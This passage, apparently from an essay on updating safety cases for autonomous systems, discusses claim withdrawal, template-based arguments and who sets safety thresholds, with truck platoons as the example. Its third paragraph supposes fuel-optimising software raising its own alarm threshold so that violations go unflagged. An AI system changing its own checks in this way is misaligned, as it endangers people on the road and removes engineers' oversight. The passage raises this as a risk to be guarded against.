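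The disagreement is easier to settle for particular kinds of update. A machine can safely withdraw a claim if it has a safe fallback. When messages go missing, the truck should immediately stop relying on the 5 m claim and every claim that depends on it. Some automatic rules could fail to withdraw those dependent claims. Denney and colleagues colour claims green, orange or red. Under their strict rule, one red claim turns the claim above it red. Under a permissive alternative, the claim above does not turn red as long as one of its supporting claims is green. If a safe gap requires both good brakes and a working radio, the permissive rule could hide a radio failure. Deleting the failed part of the argument would be just as misleading, since only the green claim about the brakes would remain.

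Filling in an approved template, as ENTRUST does, is also defensible, because the assessor has already accepted the reasoning and the checking method, and each new version changes only the configuration and the results. The assessor must also accept the model behind those results, because an outdated model can lead to a complete and well-structured argument for an unsafe configuration. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that human operators could approve major reconfigurations before the system carries them out.

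However, people should keep control of the standard of proof, including the hazards, the thresholds and the acceptable risk. If a platoon's software could raise its own threshold from 17 violations to 30, the 25 violations would no longer trigger an alarm, and the trucks would keep driving 5 m apart in tunnels. Software that optimises fuel consumption could make this change without malfunctioning, because a higher threshold allows more driving at short gaps. The FDA's procedure is similar in that the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria for a change before the FDA authorises the plan.

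Because these decisions are left to people, the whole fleet drives at 10 m and uses more fuel while the engineers investigate the tunnels. An underwater vehicle may be unable to contact its operators during a mission, so there is more reason to let it complete its own safety argument than to let a truck do so.
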